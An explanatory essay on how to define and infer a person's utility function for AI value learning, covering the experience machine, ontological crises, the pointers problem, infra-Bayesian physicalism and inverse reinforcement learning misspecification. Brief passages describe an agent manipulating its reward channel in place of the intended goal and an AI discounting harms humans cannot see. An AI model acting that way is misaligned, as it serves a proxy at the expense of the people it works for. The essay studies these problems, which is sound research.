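Huck wanted Jim to be free. If someone had sold Jim and then convinced Huck that Jim had reached a free state, Huck would have felt as relieved as if it were true, but he wouldn't have got what he wanted. A definition of a person's utility function therefore has to specify what the function assigns numbers to. These could be her experiences, states of the world whether or not she learns of them, or the world as she conceives it, which may include things that don't exist.

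### Whether to plug in

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give a person any experiences she liked. She would think and feel that she was writing a great novel or making a friend while she floated in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain. Every two years she would come out briefly to choose her next two years of experiences, but while in the tank she wouldn't know she was there.

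If she cared only about her experiences, she would have every reason to plug in. Nozick expected people to refuse. He thought they want to do certain things, not just feel as if they were doing them. They also want to be a certain kind of person, which someone floating in a tank hardly is, and they don't want to be confined to a reality that other people made.

When Dan Weijers put Nozick's question to students in *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!* (2014), 84 percent chose real life. But some may have refused to plug in because they feared the electrodes or expected the machine to break down. In a 2018 study by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven, 29 percent of participants said they would plug in, while 53 percent said they would take a pill that gave them similar experiences.

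People also tend to prefer whatever they already have, which psychologists call *status quo bias*. In *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010), Felipe De Brigard tested for this by reversing the question and asking students to imagine learning that they had been in an experience machine all along, by mistake, and could now leave.

| What students learned about their real life | Would stay in the machine | Would leave |
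|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% | 54% |
| They are in a maximum-security prison | 87% | 13% |
| They are a multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% | 50% |

If people cared about reality as much as the 84 percent suggests, far more of them should have left the machine. Only half chose to leave even when their real life would be luxurious. De Brigard concluded that people who refuse to plug in may mostly be reluctant to give up the life they know.

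The noisily rational formula gives a rough idea of how much each motive matters. Let r be the pull of reality, s the pull of the life a person is used to, and p the pull of the machine's extra pleasure, with β at 1. Weijers's result gives r + s − p = ln(84/16), or about 1.66. The first row of the table gives r − s = ln(54/46), or about 0.16, if people expect the unknown life to be about as pleasant as their own. Together these imply

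r = 0.91 + p/2 and s = 0.75 + p/2.

Reality therefore seems to matter even after allowing for habit. The estimate is crude, because it treats two groups of people as one person whose choices vary randomly. It also implies that more people should have chosen to leave the machine for a life in Monaco than for an unknown life.

Part of s may not be a bias. A student who stays may want to remain with her sister, even after learning that the machine produced the sister. She would then be staying for the sake of a person who exists only in her picture of the world, not because she prefers pleasant experiences to reality.

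Weijers tried to remove the bias toward a familiar life by asking about a stranger, Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in an experience machine and half in reality. Nearly all his best experiences happened in the machine. About 55 percent of respondents thought the machine would be best for Boris, leaving aside his effect on other people. Weijers concluded that the case gives no strong evidence for or against the view that only experiences make a life go well. But Weijers's question was about what is good for Boris, and someone can think the machine would be good for him while knowing that he would hate the idea. Nozick's original question is closer to asking what a person wants, although habit distorts the answers.

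Since the participants disagreed, a definition should be able to represent both kinds of person. This favours defining utility over states of the world. Experiences are part of the world, so such a function can represent someone who cares only about how her life feels. A function of experiences alone can't represent a dying man who buys life insurance for his children and would refuse a cheaper pill that only made him feel he had provided for them.

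### Malaria cases she will never see

Standard reinforcement learning assigns value to what the learner observes. AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, always tries to maximise the numbers that arrive in its reward channel. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) argues that this is unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent care about changes in its surroundings. The reward is only a proxy for those changes, and the agent may find it easier to manipulate the reward than to bring about the changes.

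People also care about things they don't observe. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* gives the example of someone who cares how many people suffer from malaria. It describes an obvious workaround for a theory that allows only observations. Let x be the full state of affairs, U(x) its utility, and d everything the person has done and observed. Then define

U′(d) = E[U(x) | d],

which is the average utility of all the states of affairs that fit d, weighted by how likely they are.

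Suppose a donor pays a clinic to treat a village with 1,000 cases of malaria a year. Her utility is minus the number of cases. The next year's records show none, and she knows that 95 percent of such records are honest and 5 percent are fakes that hide 1,000 cases. Then

U′(d) = 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × (−1,000) = −50.

| What happened | Score if only the records count | U′ | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clinic cured everyone | 0 | −50 | 0 |
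| The clinic faked the records without her knowledge | 0 | −50 | −1,000 |
| She told the clinic to fake them | 0 | −1,000 | −1,000 |

If only the records counted, she would order the fakes whenever they cost less than the cure. U′ removes that incentive because d includes her own instructions. For the same reason, she could refuse Nozick's machine even if her utility depended only on d. A blissful history that begins with climbing into a tank can have low utility, provided that d keeps what she has forgotten. If her probabilities are right, U and U′ have the same average under any policy, so the same choices are best under both.

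But U′ gives the real cure and the clinic's fraud the same score. This is reasonable as an estimate, since she can't tell them apart, but it causes problems when someone treats U′ as what she wants. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* lists three difficulties.

One difficulty concerns computation. "Minus the number of cases" is a simple function, but U′ has to turn every possible combination of clinic records, news reports and conversations into an estimate of that number. An agent can learn to act well in a reasonable time only if its utility function has some convenient structure, and U′ may have none even when U does.

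A guarantee about U′ also may not protect the patients, because U′ averages over possible worlds and they live in only one. Suppose researchers prove that a machine will eventually do almost as well by U′ as anything could, whichever world it is in. If the clinic fakes its records perfectly, the machine could meet this standard with a score of −50 while 1,000 people are ill.

It also becomes hard to say that two agents want the same thing. The donor and a nurse both want fewer cases, but the donor's U′ is a function of the records the donor sees, and the nurse's is a function of patients' faces and temperatures. Comparing the two functions would require a prior that covers everything either of them might see, and no natural choice exists. This matters for a machine that is supposed to adopt a person's goals, because its cameras and sensors give it different observations from hers.

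### When the model changes

A utility function over states of the world needs a way to describe those states. An agent's *ontology* is the set of things and states that its model of the world contains. De Blanc describes an agent whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent learns quantum physics, its new model may contain no clearly defined atoms, and its goal would then have no definite meaning. He calls this an *ontological crisis*.

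His solution is to translate the new model's states into the old model's. Both models must consist of a finite number of hidden states, with a probability that each action leads from one state to another and that each state produces each observation. The method then works as follows:

1. Propose a translation φ from new states to old ones, and another translation back. Either can be uncertain, so that one state corresponds to a mixture of several.
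2. Translate a new state into the old model, predict there what an action will do, and translate the result back. Measure how far this is from the new model's own prediction.
3. Do the same in the other direction, and compare the two models' predictions about observations too.
4. Choose the pair of translations with the smallest total mismatch.

Each new state s then gets the average utility of the old states t that it corresponds to:

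U_new(s) = the sum over t of φ(t | s) × U_old(t).

De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four squares and wants to stand at the right end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. The best translation from ten runs of his program matched each new end with the same old end, and divided the new middle square about equally between the two old middle squares. The right end therefore kept its utility of 1 and every other square had 0. If the old squares had been worth 0, 1, 2 and 3, the new ones would be worth about 0, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3.

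These answers look sensible, though de Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it isn't practical for large models. The method also assumes that the agent keeps the same sensors and the same possible actions.

A more basic limitation is that the translation uses only what the models predict. Suppose a father learns that a hospital switched two babies and that the boy he raised is not his biological son. His old model contained one son, and his new one contains two boys who could each count as his son. A translation that preserves predictions would presumably choose the boy he raised, because that is the boy he sees every day. Most fathers might agree, but some would also want to find the other boy, and the models' predictions can't determine how much that should matter to them.

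### Pleasing a god who may not exist

The alignment researcher John Wentworth describes a related difficulty for an AI that tries to learn what someone wants. In *The Pointers Problem*, an AI shows a person pictures from possible worlds and asks him to rank them. One world has a genocide in an obscure country. He would much prefer the world without it, but he ranks the two about equally because he doesn't notice the genocide in the pictures. An AI that relied on such rankings would learn, as *The Pointers Problem Distilled* puts it, that suffering is acceptable as long as the human can't see it.

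Wentworth argues more broadly that people's values depend on *latent variables*, quantities in a person's model of the world that she infers rather than observes. For the donor, the number of malaria cases is such a variable. The AI has a different and perhaps better model, and has to find what in that model corresponds to her variable. This may be easy for malaria cases, but some variables correspond to nothing in the AI's model.

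Consider a religious woman who is deciding how to spend her Saturdays. She believes that God is pleased by 10 if she goes to worship and by 2 if she helps at a food bank. Apart from God, worship is worth 3 to her for the music and the company, and the food bank is worth 7 because it feeds people. If q is the probability that God exists as she conceives him, then

worship = 10q + 3,

food bank = 2q + 7.

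Worship scores higher than the food bank if q, the probability that God exists, is above 1/2. With her own q of 0.95, worship scores 12.5 and the food bank scores 8.9. An AI with a q of 0.01 would score worship at 3.1 and the food bank at 7.02, and would send her to the food bank.

The AI could defend this as correcting a factual belief, as it would for someone who had the wrong address for the food bank. But the woman would probably say that it had ignored the most important thing in her life. She may also want to lead a faithful life, and not only to have God receive it well. If so, much of the 10 belongs to the worship itself and should count regardless of what the AI believes. Her choices on Saturdays don't show how the 10 divides between these two wants, because she has always acted on both together.

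This is harder if the AI's model doesn't include God at all, because there is then no q to multiply by. The AI could drop the want, serve it according to her own model, or ask what she would want if she lost her faith. *Ontological Crisis* gives loss of faith as a clear human example, in which goals that came from a particular view of life can suddenly stop making sense and the person has to rebuild her preferences.

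Her policy includes what she would do if she lost her faith. If she would give up worship and spend every Saturday at the food bank, that is some evidence that she cared about hungry people all along. But losing her faith might also change what she values, as having a child might, and her later choices would then reflect the values of a different person she could have become. A woman who is certain of her religion would not want an AI to arrange her present life around those values.

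### Putting value on propositions

Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, has proposed that utility needn't range over complete descriptions of the world at all. He uses a framework developed by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker, in which a person assigns a value to each *proposition* she can consider, such as "nobody in the village has malaria". The values have to fit her probabilities. If A and B can't both be true, then

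V(A or B) = [P(A) × V(A) + P(B) × V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

For the donor, "the records show no cases" means that the clinic either cured everyone or faked the records. The proposition's value is again −50, but she reached it without describing a whole world or defining illness in terms of atoms. When she learns new physics, she can add propositions about particles and keep the old ones about people.

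Kosoy agrees that changing ontologies are a real problem, but thinks this framework offers at most a hint of a solution. Someone would still have to specify the language of the propositions, explain how new observations change their values, and prove that an agent built this way behaves well. The religious woman's case supports Kosoy's criticism. "God is pleased" can keep its value in Demski's framework, but an AI that doesn't share the woman's concepts still has to decide what to do about it.

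Kosoy also thinks that the framework is unnecessary. If she cares about people, she says, her utility function comes with a model of what a person is, and anything that fits the model counts. New physics then adds detail about how people work, but she still values them as the model describes them. This account works well for malaria, since doctors could learn about parasites without changing what they meant by a sick child. It works less well for the switched babies, because the new facts affect what counts as a son.

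Demski replied that people move between ways of describing the world, such as an economist's and a hippie's, and that reconciling the values in them takes philosophical work that may never end. He also asked about someone who wants beautiful things to exist even if nobody sees them. Kosoy found this too vague to evaluate without knowing what counts as a "thing". She can imagine a person valuing wild nature, for example, if nature is already part of their ontology. She would treat the move between economist and hippie as a change in preferences over time, and leave an AI to learn how people's preferences change.

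They also disagree about goals that no program can evaluate. For example, a utility function might give 1 if someone ever presses a button and 0 otherwise, and nobody could confirm the 0 by waiting. Demski wants to allow such goals, and suggests that an agent needs only computable values for the propositions it encounters. Kosoy answers with a button whose pressing depends on whether a randomly chosen program ever halts. An agent could simulate this button for any number of rounds, but no program can compute the probability that someone eventually presses it. She also doubts that anyone needs such goals.

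### Putting value on computations

Kosoy's own solution uses infra-Bayesian physicalism, the theory her proposed AI would use to locate its user. In this theory, utility depends on which computations the universe runs and on their results. The computations needn't take place in a computer. In *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, Ogren (2025) counts laying 63 tiles in seven rows of nine as computing 7 × 9, and also counts a person's experiences as computations, though far longer ones.

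A patient's fever then counts whether or not the donor hears about it. The donor and the nurse can also have the same utility function, even though they make separate observations, because everyone's utility is about the same thing.

Under this theory, a woman in Nozick's experience machine may run the same computations as she would at a real dinner with friends. Her friends are missing, though, unless the machine also simulates them in full, in which case they count as really having dinner with her. A utility function of this kind can therefore represent her wish for real company, but not a preference for friends of flesh and blood over a simulation that runs every computation their bodies would.

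The original version was also restricted by what Kosoy calls the *monotonicity principle*, which says that running more computations can never make things worse. In her example, an agent cares only about the experiences of being in a red room and being in a green room. Having neither experience must be the worst outcome and having both must be the best, even if the agent finds the green room unbearable. The principle also implies that destroying the universe is always the worst outcome, and that adding a separate world full of misery can't be bad overall. Many people would disagree, and Kosoy considered this the strongest objection to the theory.

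The restriction came from the way the theory handled uncertainty. An agent of this kind considers a set of possibilities and prepares for the worst of them. Under the original rules, it could never rule out that every computation was running. If it had counted suffering as bad, it would have had to assume that the suffering was happening whatever it did, leaving it no reason to prevent any.

Ogren describes new rules that remove the restriction by assuming, roughly, that a program isn't running unless the physical facts require it. An agent can then prefer a world without malaria to the same world with it. Ogren, who is married to Kosoy and credits her with all the mathematics, proves that the new rules are consistent and have several convenient properties. One odd property is that an agent with no information about physics or computation would conclude that the two are unrelated.

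The repair is incomplete. Ogren says the theory's biggest gap is now that it has no account of how such an agent would learn, including a proof that its mistakes stay within limits. Kosoy expects an agent to be able to learn that a program is running, but not to learn with confidence that one isn't. The donor wants to know that nobody is ill, the kind of fact that would be hardest for the agent to establish.

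Martín Soto raised two other doubts in 2022. The theory detects which results the universe contains information about, and he questioned whether this is the same as detecting which programs run. He imagined a room where a computer searches for a contradiction in a mathematical theory and gives a man an electric shock if it finds one. Another program does the same search with no man involved. Anyone who knows the second program's answer also knows whether the man would scream, so the theory might detect a scream when nobody is there. Kosoy replied that a real man in the room would also produce many other results, such as his thoughts while he waits. The second program produces none of these, so the theory can distinguish the two cases.

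Soto's other doubt was that the theory has no well-defined way to count how many times the universe runs the same computation. Many people would think two simulated patients suffering in exactly the same way is twice as bad as one. Soto granted that the number may make no real difference, as Kosoy thinks. But the user may still care about it, and the AI would then have to translate the user's values into a theory that can't represent some of them.

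A widow who wants her late husband's soul to be at peace would face the same problem. In Kosoy's terms, her husband can be at peace only if the universe runs a computation that counts as him. An AI that adopted her goals might therefore build a simulation of him and keep it content. She could accept every fact about how the simulation works and still say it has nothing to do with what she wanted.

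## Evidence that a definition picks out the intended target

The widow could look at the simulation of her husband and say it wasn't what she wanted, but only after the machine had built it. A researcher would like to find such errors before any machine acts on a definition. The usual way to check a model of a person is to see how well it predicts what they do.

### What accurate predictions leave open

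Accurate predictions of a person's behavior can't establish that a definition captures what she wants. By Bayes' rule, an observation changes the odds between two explanations only if they gave it different probabilities. Suppose a cyclist usually takes the bus when it rains. She might hate getting soaked and plan sensibly, or she might love getting soaked and consistently choose the opposite of what she wants. If both explanations give her a 90 percent chance of taking the bus on a rainy morning, watching her for a thousand rainy mornings won't change the odds between them.

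A failed prediction can still rule out a model of a person. If a model predicts that the man with the bad back will stop seeing his physiotherapist, and he keeps going, something in the model is wrong. But the error could be in his reward function, his planner, his beliefs or the researcher's records. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study errors in the records. Suppose a doctor withholds a drug because the patient looks grey, and nobody writes that down. To someone who has only the chart, the doctor seems careless or uninterested in the patient's recovery. Benac and colleagues look for the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make such decisions look optimal.

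Predicting what someone will do in new conditions is a harder test. Suppose a man takes an umbrella whenever his barometer falls. If he sees a child tamper with the barometer to make it fall, he will leave the umbrella at home only if he understands that the barometer indicates rain and doesn't cause it. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines how far past behaviour determines an agent's model of the world, and therefore what the agent might do after such a change. Correctly predicting the man's choice would be good evidence about his beliefs, but it wouldn't exclude the backwards planner, who would act as he does in every situation, including this one.

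A method's returning a single, definite answer isn't evidence that the answer is what the person wants. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that when a person doesn't choose in the way a method assumes, the inferred reward function is still well defined but may not be the person's own.

### The theorems Kosoy wants

*Project proposal testing the ibp definition of agent* describes a plan by outside researchers to understand and test Kosoy's definition of agency. Kosoy advised them to aim for two theorems. The first would show that an agent's behaviour determines its utility function almost uniquely in the long run if the agent has a very high score. The second would show that a helper that infers this function and has some advantage over the agent, such as being able to observe more, gets better results for the agent over a long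 enough period than the agent could get alone.

The first theorem would show that the definition gives strong agents a definite answer, but not that the answer is correct. A definition that always returned the correct utility function with its sign flipped would also give a definite answer. The second theorem would rule out that definition, because a helper who used it would do harm.

The second theorem is also harder to satisfy than it looks. Suppose the cyclist has to choose her transport the night before, without a forecast, and it rains on half of all mornings. A wet ride is worth −30 to her, a dry ride 0 and the bus −10. Cycling averages −15, so she takes the bus. Swapping the values of wet and dry rides would change neither the average nor her choice. Now suppose a machine with a perfect forecast chooses for her.

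| Who chooses | On rainy mornings | On dry mornings | Average by her own function |
|---|---|---|---|
| She does, without a forecast | Bus | Bus | −10 |
| A machine with her own function | Bus | Bicycle | −5 |
| A machine with the exchanged function | Bicycle | Bus | −20 |

The machine's forecast halves her losses if the machine uses the right utility function and doubles them if it uses the exchanged one, even though the exchanged function fits everything she does when she chooses alone. Her complete policy would distinguish the two functions if it covered what she would do with a forecast, but it may not cover this if only the machine's sensors can detect tomorrow's weather.

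Researchers have proved that a machine can sometimes do better than the person it learns from. Abdel Sadek and colleagues cite a method for doing this that Syed and Schapire published in 2007. It requires the observer to know in advance which features of a situation count in the person's favour and which count against, so the observer assumes part of the answer.

Kosoy's theorems would show that the definition finds the utility function in agents assumed to have one. Someone would still have to show that the smoker is enough like those agents. A related argument appears in *Agent structure problem*, which discusses whether a system that behaves like an agent must also be built like one. A proof that it must would be a fairly strong argument that the proof's definition of "agent" is natural, but such a definition could still count the smoker's craving among her goals.

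### Planting a utility function and looking for it

Researchers can build an artificial agent with a reward function they choose and check whether a method recovers it. Shah and colleagues did this with simulated people on grids. MacDermott and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness suits such tests because researchers can compute it for a known utility function. Kosoy's measure is harder to test because it depends on description complexity, which no program can compute exactly. Researchers planned to test her definition only in a small artificial setting.

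A method can fail such a test because it assumes the wrong kind of planner. *Human irrationality* reports that, in simulations of people with various failings, wrongly assuming they were noisily rational harmed the inference far more than the failings did. In one example, a person who looks at most four steps ahead walks to a small reward at the bottom of a grid because she can't see the larger one at the top. If she is assumed to be noisily rational, her choice implies that the bottom reward can't be much smaller than the top one.

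No model of a person will be perfect, so it matters how accurate the model has to be. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) proves that a method that assumes perfect planning works only if the person plans perfectly. The noisily rational formula works under weaker conditions. If a person takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best one most often, the formula leads to a reward function with the same best policies as hers, whatever the pattern of her other choices. The child who points at five treats doesn't meet this condition, because her most frequent choice is the worse one. The formula ranks all policies correctly only if it describes the person's choices exactly, except that it can have the wrong value for β, the number that measures her reliability.

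Neither assumption is robust to a wrong discount factor or to wrong probabilities for what an action leads to. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee a nearly correct result, contrary to what Skalse and Abate presumed in 2022. They measure error on a scale from 0, when two reward functions rank all policies alike, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. If the assumed discount factor is wrong by any amount, an error below 0.5 cannot be guaranteed.

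Reward shaping shows why. Suppose a researcher assumes a discount factor of 0.98 per step, when the cyclist's is really 0.99. The reward functions that fit her behaviour under his assumption include one that adds 980 points when she reaches the bridge and takes away 1,000 when she leaves it one step later. At 0.98 these cancel, because

980 − 0.98 × 1,000 = 0.

With her real discount factor of 0.99, the numbers add up to −10, so a machine that used this function and that discount factor would have a reason to avoid the bridge. If each number were a hundred times larger, the penalty would be 1,000.

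A small error in estimating how often it rains has a similar effect. The function that gives 1,000 for a wet ride and −1,030 for a dry one matches an ordinary dislike of rain if it rains on exactly half of all mornings. If it rains on 51 percent, the average ride is worth about 5 under that function and about −15 under the ordinary one.

Skalse and Abate also prove that a tiny change in the observed policy can produce almost the largest possible error. Such an error matters less when the person is nearly indifferent. If she picks A over B 501 times in a thousand, she seems to prefer A, and if she picks it 499 times, she seems to prefer B. These rankings are opposites, but by her own utility function she would lose very little if a machine acted on the wrong one.

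Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They too find that a small error in the model can ruin the inference. For any set of recorded actions on a continuous scale, they can describe a person who is almost exactly as the model assumes, but whose inferred reward function is badly wrong. However, this person has to be biased at precisely the actions the researcher happened to record, which is unlikely in practice. Under a further condition they prove that

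average squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × error in the model of the person.

The model's error is the gap between its probabilities and the person's real ones, averaged over the situations she gets into. The number c measures how quickly the fit to her behaviour worsens as a reward function moves away from the best one. Halving the model's error then halves the limit on the error in the reward. Roughly, the condition requires that someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla never switches to vanilla because chocolate gets even better. Hong and colleagues think many natural biases meet this condition, but they also give a simple navigation task that doesn't.

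One study tested whether a more accurate model of how people behave gives a better estimate of what they want. It used simulated people who were short-sighted or overestimated their control, and then ten real people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. As the researchers made their assumed model more like the real players, their estimate of the pad's location improved.

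The two groups reach different conclusions largely because they set the method different tasks. In Hong and colleagues' experiments, the method had to find a single number, such as the pad's position, and they assumed that the data would determine it. Skalse and Abate allow every possible reward function. They also object to measuring error by the numerical distance between two functions. For example, a function that gives A a reward of 0.01 and B a reward of 0 is very close to one that gives A −0.01 and B 0, but the two rank A and B in opposite orders. They grant that excluding some reward functions in advance might avoid the worst errors, provided the true one is not excluded. The designer of a game can guarantee this, but guaranteeing it for a person's values would require already knowing a good deal about them.

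*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a person who is slightly mistaken about the goal. If a reward function close to the correct one explains what she does in every environment, a machine that uses the inferred function in a new environment will do about as well as she would. Rawat and Rust report a 2022 proof that sufficiently varied environments can guarantee good results in new ones even if the reward function is not fully determined.

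These results help with a player who aims a little to the left of the landing pad. They help much less with the smoker, because the function that explains her smoking isn't close to the one she endorses. A planted test also can't show which of the two functions is hers, because the researcher knows the right answer in such a test only because he chose it.

### Agreement among independent measures

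Psychologists face a similar problem with traits such as anxiety, which nobody can observe directly. In "Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" (1955), Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl asked how to check a test when no single outcome is accepted as the correct measure of the trait. They proposed working out what else should be true if the test measures anxiety, and then checking those predictions. Anxious people might score higher before surgery, for example, and lower after treatment.

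For a person's wants, a researcher could compare the inferred utility function with her choices, her statements, what she later regrets, what she chooses when well informed, and what people who know her well think she wants. Suppose each of these is right 70 percent of the time about whether she wants to change jobs. If all five agree, their errors are independent and the two answers were equally likely beforehand, the odds in favour of their answer are

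(0.7 / 0.3)⁵ ≈ 69 to 1.

That is a probability of nearly 99 percent. But if all five reflect one influence, such as a family that taught her never to leave a secure job, together they provide no more evidence than one of them does, and the probability is still 70 percent.

Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske added a second requirement in 1959. Measures of the same trait by different methods should agree, and measures of different traits should not agree merely because they use the same method. Suppose researchers study how much people want exercise and how much they want company, and measure each with both people's choices and a questionnaire. The numbers in this invented example are correlations across people.

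| Scores compared | A good result | A bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Wanting exercise: choices and questionnaire | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Questionnaire: wanting exercise and wanting company | 0.1 | 0.7 |

If the result is bad, the questionnaire probably measures how readily people say yes. The gym experiment included this kind of check. Signing a contract was a poor measure of wanting to exercise, because many people signed contracts to exercise more and also contracts to exercise less.

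Good measures of what a person wants may disagree because they measure different things. A smoker's choices may accurately reflect the pull of cigarettes, and her statements may accurately reflect what she endorses. If each measure agrees with other evidence of the same kind, a researcher has found two wants and a good measure of each. The researcher can then check whether a definition picks out the want it was meant to capture, but the agreement doesn't show which want a machine should serve.

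### Deciding the verdicts in advance

A more direct test is to apply a definition to cases in which nobody seriously disputes what the person wants. The researcher should write down the verdicts before calculating anything, because otherwise it is too easy to adjust the definition to match. In the invented scores for the child with the treats, shortening one exception from ten bits to five reversed the agency measure's result. A researcher who could choose the programming language afterwards might well find one that gave the desired result.

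A list of such cases might include:

- a child who understands the rule but loses treats by pointing at the larger tray, and wants more treats;
- a man who eats a pie without knowing it is poisoned, and doesn't want poison;
- a woman who runs for a train, misses it, and wanted to catch it;
- a policy that someone produced by tossing coins, which isn't evidence of wanting anything.

Kosoy conjectures that if a program turns coin tosses into a policy, the policy's average agency score is roughly no higher than the length of the program. A short program that produces random behaviour would then hardly ever produce a policy that counts as a strong agent.

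Getting several of these cases wrong is strong evidence against a definition, and getting them right is weaker evidence for it. This is because a definition based on what people choose when calm and one based on what they endorse after reflection could both get all four right and still give different answers for the wine drinker who learned as a child that pleasure is sinful. More easy cases won't distinguish these definitions, and using her case as a test requires a verdict that many people would dispute.

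### What buying a commitment shows

Evidence about a person's self-control can seem to settle such disputes. Suppose a *self-control* model implies a 40 percent chance that a smoker will buy a contract that fines her for smoking. A *pure-preference* model, in which she smokes because she prefers to, implies a 5 percent chance. If the two models are equally likely beforehand and she buys the contract, the probability of the self-control model becomes

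0.5 × 0.40 / (0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.89.

If she had refused the contract, the probability of the self-control model would have fallen to 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.95), or about 39 percent. These likelihoods are invented, and the result also depends on which models the researcher includes. Suppose he adds a third model, in which she is confused about contracts and has a 40 percent chance of signing any contract, and he starts with all three models equally likely. After she signs, the self-control and confusion models each have a probability of about 47 percent.

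He could then offer her a contract that fines her for *not* smoking. Suppose she has a 5 percent chance of accepting it under each of the first two models. If she refuses, the probability of the self-control model rises to 57 percent and that of the confusion model falls to 36 percent.

But the researcher can't learn which of her selves a machine ought to serve by making her more offers. Suppose the researcher splits the original self-control model into two versions. In one, her calm morning self is right about what she wants. In the other, her evening self is right, and her morning self is repeating what her parents taught her. Both versions describe the same behaviour, so both give her a 40 percent chance of buying.

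| Account | Before the purchase | After the purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Self-control problem, and the morning self is right | 25% | 44% |
| Self-control problem, and the evening self is right | 25% | 44% |
| Pure preference | 50% | 11% |

The purchase makes both halves more likely and leaves them equally likely. A researcher who reports an 89 percent probability that she wants to quit has in effect assigned the second row zero probability from the start. He may have good reasons for that, but her purchase doesn't support it.

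*Whose Ally Is Your Agent* (Schrage, 2026) raises the same issue about AI assistants. Schrage argues that an assistant that books a meeting on its user's impulse has sided with the user's impulsive self against the strategic one, in a conflict the user may not know about. He asks on what authority the assistant does this and how anyone could measure it. An experiment could measure how often the assistant gives in to impulses that the user later regrets, but it would not settle whether the later self has the authority to overrule the earlier one.

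### Whether the tests are circular

Each of these tests depends on the researcher's prior judgement that, for example, a child wants more treats, regret is evidence of a mistake, or a simulated person is enough like a real one. But the researcher can check the definition only if he already knows what people want, and then it may seem that he doesn't need it.

Mindermann and Armstrong compare their theorem to David Hume's argument that no description of how things are can establish how they ought to be without some further assumption. They also consider a way around the problem, which is that apparent mistakes may have been sensible uses of limited brainpower in the environments where humans evolved. Evolution would then supply a standard that doesn't depend on anyone's judgement. They reply that this idea would be extremely difficult to apply and would require human goals to roughly match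 what evolution selects for, which they don't, since a couple who use contraception aren't mistaken about what they want.

A test that starts from fallible judgements can still be useful. Cronbach and Meehl gave the example of temperature. People first judged temperature by touch, and they trusted early thermometers partly because the readings mostly agreed with it. Thermometers turned out to be more consistent than touch. A given substance melted at nearly the same reading every time, and physicists later explained why. Eventually people could use thermometers to correct their sense of touch, for instance when a metal railing felt colder than a wooden one at the same temperature.

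The philosopher Nelson Goodman described a similar method for rules of reasoning, and John Rawls applied it to ethics under the name *reflective equilibrium*. People revise both their general principles and their judgements about cases until the two agree. If a definition implies that the child wants fewer treats, we should change the definition. If a definition gets a hundred clear cases right but implies that a woman wants to leave a job she says she loves, she might do better to reconsider whether she loves it. The weakness of this method is that people who start with different judgements may end up with different definitions. Someone who trusts calm plans and someone who trusts spontaneous enjoyment could each reach a stable view of the wine drinker.

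Kosoy hopes that a mature theory will settle the confusing cases, and doesn't think philosophical argument alone can resolve whether people have utility functions. She would develop the theory, check that it meets intuitive requirements, compare it with cognitive science, and see what it implies in those cases. If the theory is right, it will become a source of intuitions itself, as physics did for temperature. She grants that treating a person as an agent with definite values is an approximation. She compares it to the sun's centre of mass, which astronomers use without trouble even though it isn't perfectly well defined, since it is unclear which particles belong to the sun.

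This comparison works well where every reasonable way of drawing the boundary gives nearly the same answer. Moving the edge of the sun slightly hardly changes its centre of mass, but attributing the smoker's craving to her reward function instead of her planner reverses the conclusion about what she wants. We could still trust a theory to decide her case if it had worked well enough in others. But the theory would have to explain why one of the smoker's selves is mistaken, not just give that self a lower score, in the same way that physicists could explain why metal feels colder than wood at the same temperature.

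Armstrong proposes stating the normative assumptions openly and drawing on those that people seem to share. For example, a designer might specify that a want counts for less if the person regrets it within a day. Critics can object to a stated rule much more easily than to one hidden in the choice of a programming language or a set of training examples. But people can share a bad assumption, since nearly everyone Huck knew would have agreed that his lie was a mistake. The designer also has to test the rule, presumably on the same kinds of cases.

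These replies are compatible. A researcher could state his assumptions, revise them as cases come up and give the resulting theory more weight as it succeeds. Stating the assumptions seems to matter most, because otherwise nobody can tell whether an improvement came from a better theory or from an exception added to protect the old one.

### What would refute a definition

A test can count against a definition only if the definition's supporters agree beforehand on what it is meant to capture and which cases have clear answers. The definition then fails if the person and informed observers all reject its answer even when its input is complete. The noisily rational formula has already failed this way in the case of the child with the treats, though it has not failed as a tool for predicting where taxi drivers will go.

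Researchers could also refute a definition by testing it on an artificial agent built to pursue a known goal. The definition would be wrong for that agent if, when applied to the agent's exact policy, it clearly ranked an incompatible goal above the known one. It would also be wrong if a better-informed helper using the inferred utility function repeatedly left the agent worse off, as judged by the known goal. A tie between several utility functions would be a milder failure, and would matter only if they recommended different actions.

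A chess player would be a good test for Kosoy's measure. Suppose a beginner studies every evening but always loses to her sister, who is an expert. Few people would doubt that she wants to win. But she would win just as many games against her sister by resigning on the first move, so those results don't raise the score for "wants to win". That goal might still score well, because the measure averages over many possible worlds and she would beat weaker opponents in some of them. If the full calculation ranked "wants to lose" above "wants to win", the definition would have failed a clear case.

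Kosoy could answer that she expects reliable results only for agents with very high scores. The definition could then still work for expert players, but someone would have to show that ordinary people score high enough for it to apply to them. If, after seeing the result, her supporters instead added a clause about playing against experts, they would need to test the new version on cases they hadn't used to write it.
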